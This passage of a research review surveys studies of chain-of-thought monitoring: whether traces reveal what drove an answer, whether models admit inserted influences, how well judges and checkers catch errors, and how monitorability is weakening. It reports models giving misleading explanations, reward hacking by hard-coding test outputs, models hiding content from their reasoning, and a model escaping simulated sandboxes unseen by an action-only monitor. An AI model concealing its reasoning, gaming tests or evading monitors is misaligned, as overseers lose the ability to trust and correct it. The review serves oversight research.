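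Fault injection would probably show that such a trace affects the model's answer, but a monitor reading it would still miss the influence of the patient's sex. The experiment is limited evidence about dangerous behaviour because the tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The score also doesn't penalise false claims of influence, so a model could get a perfect score by listing every fact as an influence.

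Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself requires a long stretch of dedicated reasoning. This would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues. A model may have to write out a complicated plan to steal data, but it can be biased by a patient's sex without reasoning about it. Before relying on a trace, a developer should therefore ask whether the behaviour of concern, and not just the task, requires written reasoning.

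### Asking the model what influenced it

When a trace doesn't explain an answer, a monitor can ask the model for an explanation, but *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* suggests that the reply may be unreliable even when the trace contains the explanation.

Hao and colleagues used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out, for either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). They collected 45,000 samples, 15,000 without an inserted thought and 15,000 with each kind of reason. They then asked the model why it had left the item out, which gave 30,000 further responses.

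| Model | Item included, no inserted thought | Item included, extreme reason | Item included, plausible reason | Influence admitted, extreme reason | Influence admitted, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

A response counted as an admission only if it restated the inserted reason as the model's own. Other responses usually gave an unrelated explanation, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

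Some of the admission rates are probably too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered samples, including those where the model had kept the item on the list and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the samples with a plausible reason. If all its admissions came from the other 56.4%, its admission rate among actual omissions was about 63%, not 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

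The paper describes the models as concealing the influence. As evidence, it reports that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations had a correlation of up to 0.56 with a pattern associated with sycophancy, but only up to 0.41 with a pattern for dishonesty. Both figures are the highest among the tested items, so they are weak evidence of deliberate deception. The models also had to explain a thought they would almost never have written themselves.

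The experiment gives one reason to monitor reasoning traces. A reader of the altered trace would have seen the instruction to leave out Einstein, whereas the model's later explanation would usually have misled anyone who relied on it.

### Can a reader find the steps that matter?

The decisive sentence in the Einstein example is easy to spot. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du and colleagues) tested whether language models can find the consequential steps in ordinary mathematical reasoning, and checked their choices against the advantage estimates described earlier.

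The researchers used four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges to rate how much each step had changed the chance of the final answer. They also fine-tuned the same models as critics, using 80% of the data from five sets of mathematics problems. They tested the judges and critics on the remaining 20% and on a sixth set. All the traces in the main test came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off.

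The score measures how well a ranking puts consequential steps ahead of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 because only about 2% of the steps are consequential. The labels for which steps are consequential come from a limited number of rollouts, so even a perfect reader couldn't score 1. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half.

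| | Traces with correct answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | About 0.6 |

Without fine-tuning, even the best judge scored nine times lower than the ceiling on the five familiar sets and six times lower on the sixth. Judges improved with size, but critics did not improve much.

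A monitor with little time might look only at the steps that a critic ranks highest. Among the top 0.5% of steps on the familiar sets, the stronger critics were right 55–60% of the time in traces with wrong answers, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In traces with correct answers they were right only 8–16% of the time, against a ceiling of 72%. The critics may do well on traces with wrong answers partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can recognise without following the reasoning.

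Despite the low scores, a monitor may correctly flag a trace for misbehaviour without being able to identify the step that tipped the outcome. A step's advantage depends on what the model would probably have written instead, which isn't in the trace. This limitation matters most in investigations, where someone reads a trace after an incident to find out what went wrong.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026) presents nine harder tests, in which the trace omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Human reviewers and leading language models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. The researchers also tried counts of particular words, classifiers that read the model's activations, and an agent with tools for inspecting the model. No single method was best on every task, but a combination of methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven. The researchers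 chose these tasks because reading the trace fails on them, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Planting errors to test the checker

A monitor's past record doesn't show how many problems it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Error seeding estimates this by planting known errors and counting how many the checker finds. Suppose an editor adds 20 errors to a manuscript, and a proofreader finds 15 of them along with 30 errors that were already there. If the proofreader finds both kinds equally often, the 30 are about 75% of the original errors, so the manuscript had about 40 and the proofreader missed about 10 of them.

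The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the proofreader finds original errors only half as often as planted ones, the 30 found are 37.5% of the total, so the manuscript had 80 original errors and 50 remain.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, applied error seeding to judges of mathematical reasoning. CoT-Pass@k is a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts reaches the correct answer and a judge model approves its reasoning. The researchers took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four altered versions of each. Three judges then voted three times on every version. The table shows how often the majority approved:

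| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | About 85% | About 92% | About 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash rejected 7% of the solutions with a wrong number in the middle, but it also rejected 7% of the unaltered ones. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a detection rate of about zero, and the other two judges did no better. In an audit without the unaltered versions, V4-Flash would have appeared to find some of the errors.

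V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 seem to have mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. They approved more wrong answers when the same wrong value appeared throughout the solution, even though those solutions contained more errors. R1-distill, the judge that the score's developers originally used, approved most wrong answers whether or not the wrong value appeared throughout.

Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used each changed number, so some changes may have been harmless, and a judge might reasonably have treated them as minor slips. The judges also weren't the strongest available models, but Taşaltı and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which frontier judges found no flaws in up to half of a set of solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning.

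Seeded errors are often easier to find than natural ones, so a good detection rate on them may overstate how well a monitor catches natural errors. If an experimenter changes 96 to 98 but leaves the next line as 96 − 20 = 76, the two lines contradict each other. A model that makes the mistake itself usually carries it forward, and the audit suggests that this consistency makes errors harder to catch. Edits can also leave traces, such as the visible break where the last quarter of the reasoning is missing or the fixed template in Saffarini's experiment.

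Natural errors also tend to come from harder problems, where a checker trained on similar data may share the same misunderstanding. Tests of misbehaviour monitors carry a similar risk if they plant blunt statements of bad intent, because a real case might contain only innocent-sounding sentences. A fairer test would use errors or misbehaviour that models produced on their own, have people confirm them, and report the detection rate separately from the rate for planted cases.

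### Deciding where to put checkers

Checking every stage of a large task can be slow and expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied workflows in which several calls to a language model each handle part of a task and pass their results on. Adding a verifier to a single call increased the time by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times. They used fault injection to find which calls most needed a verifier.

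Their fault model has three types, with frequencies based on an earlier study of real failures in systems with multiple agents:

- altered instructions, which represent a misunderstood task (28.63%);
- missing context from earlier nodes (18.68%);
- faulty output, which represents wrong reasoning or a failed operation (52.69%).

Ro and colleagues set the models to minimise randomness and run the workflow without a fault. They then inject a fault at one node, rerun everything after it, and measure how much the final accuracy falls. A node's vulnerability is the weighted average fall over the fault model. For example, if the three types of fault reduced accuracy by 10, 5 and 40 percentage points, the vulnerability would be about 25 points.

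Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults did the most harm at the last node, followed by the first. Later nodes could often repair errors made in the middle. Nodes that combined results from many others were more vulnerable, but the number of nodes that used a node's result made little difference. Sherlock therefore puts verifiers on the last node, then the first, then the middle nodes with the most inputs, until it reaches a spending limit.

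The complete system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without verifiers. It also chooses which kind of verifier to use and lets later nodes start before verification finishes, so not all of its results can be attributed to the placement rule.

The high vulnerability of the last node partly follows from the design, since replacing the last output with a faulty one changes the result, much like changing the answer line of a trace. Vulnerability also measures how much harm a fault does once it occurs, not how likely the node is to have one. If one node fails 2% of the time and lowers accuracy by 25 points when it does, and another fails 20% of the time and lowers it by 10 points, the first reduces average accuracy by 0.5 points and the second by 2 points, so the second needs a verifier more.

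The same approach could direct expensive checks, such as human review, to particular parts of a trace. But a safety monitor needs a different measure of harm. If an agent sends private data to the wrong person halfway through a task and still completes it correctly, Sherlock's accuracy measure records no harm.

### Reasoning that is never written

Textual faults can test only the reasoning that a model writes down. If the model works out an intermediate result internally and uses it without writing it down, there is no sentence to change, so an experiment could test every step of the trace and still miss part of the reasoning. Researchers can alter internal activations instead, but only if they have access to the model.

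Testing a model without a trace shows how much it can do internally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

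According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. A fault-injection result can therefore go out of date quickly, because a new model may not need a trace for questions that an older model could solve only with one.

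OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what appears in its trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

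In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over their reasoning. AISI's later tests found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't show how often models do it without being told.

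Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe replacement for monitoring its reasoning. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting an action-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% is for a pre-release version without its safeguards and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

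### Training models to rely on their traces

Developers could also try to make traces more informative through training. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from three properties that they think a trace should have. With *P* for the question, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, these are:

- *sufficiency*: H(*A* | *C*) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains after reading the trace;
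- *completeness*: I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, meaning that the question reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the trace is known;
- *necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

Fault injection tests only whether reasoning steps are necessary for the answer. The thyroid traces would fail a test of completeness, because the patient's sex helped determine the answer but did not appear in the reasoning.

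In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and an update then strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Jia and colleagues kept the attempts and rewards the same and tried four changes to the update. The most consistently successful, called CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. Two others block the direct route from the question to the answer, and the fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the question.

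They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the hinted value appear in the trace more often. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most hints were correct, and in those cases a trace that properly worked out the answer would contain the same number.

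A fault-injection test provides better evidence. The researchers changed the hint's value in either the question or the trace and compared how much each change shifted the answer. Under ordinary training, the value in the question increasingly outweighed the value in the trace. Under CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, changing the value in the trace shifted the answer about as much as changing it in the question, or more.

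In the second task, models were rewarded for repairing faulty code so that it passed a set of visible tests. Many learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces almost never revealed this trick after ordinary training, but they revealed it much more often after training with CoT Gradient and two of the other methods. The models still cheated, but a monitor would have had a better chance of noticing.

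The improvement also carried over to a situation absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow the hints, but when the model did follow one, about 90% of the traces showed this reliance in some form.

One of their checks again shows that disclosing a hint can differ from depending on the trace. Among answers that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace affected Qwen's answers less than the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable. It is also possible that Qwen disclosed the hint more often but depended less on what it wrote.

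Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a different method that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly trained to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made harder to monitor. In models without such damage, it made the traces more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. A model could earn some of this reward just by repeating the answer in its trace, so the better prediction of unsafe responses is more useful evidence than a closer match between trace and answer.
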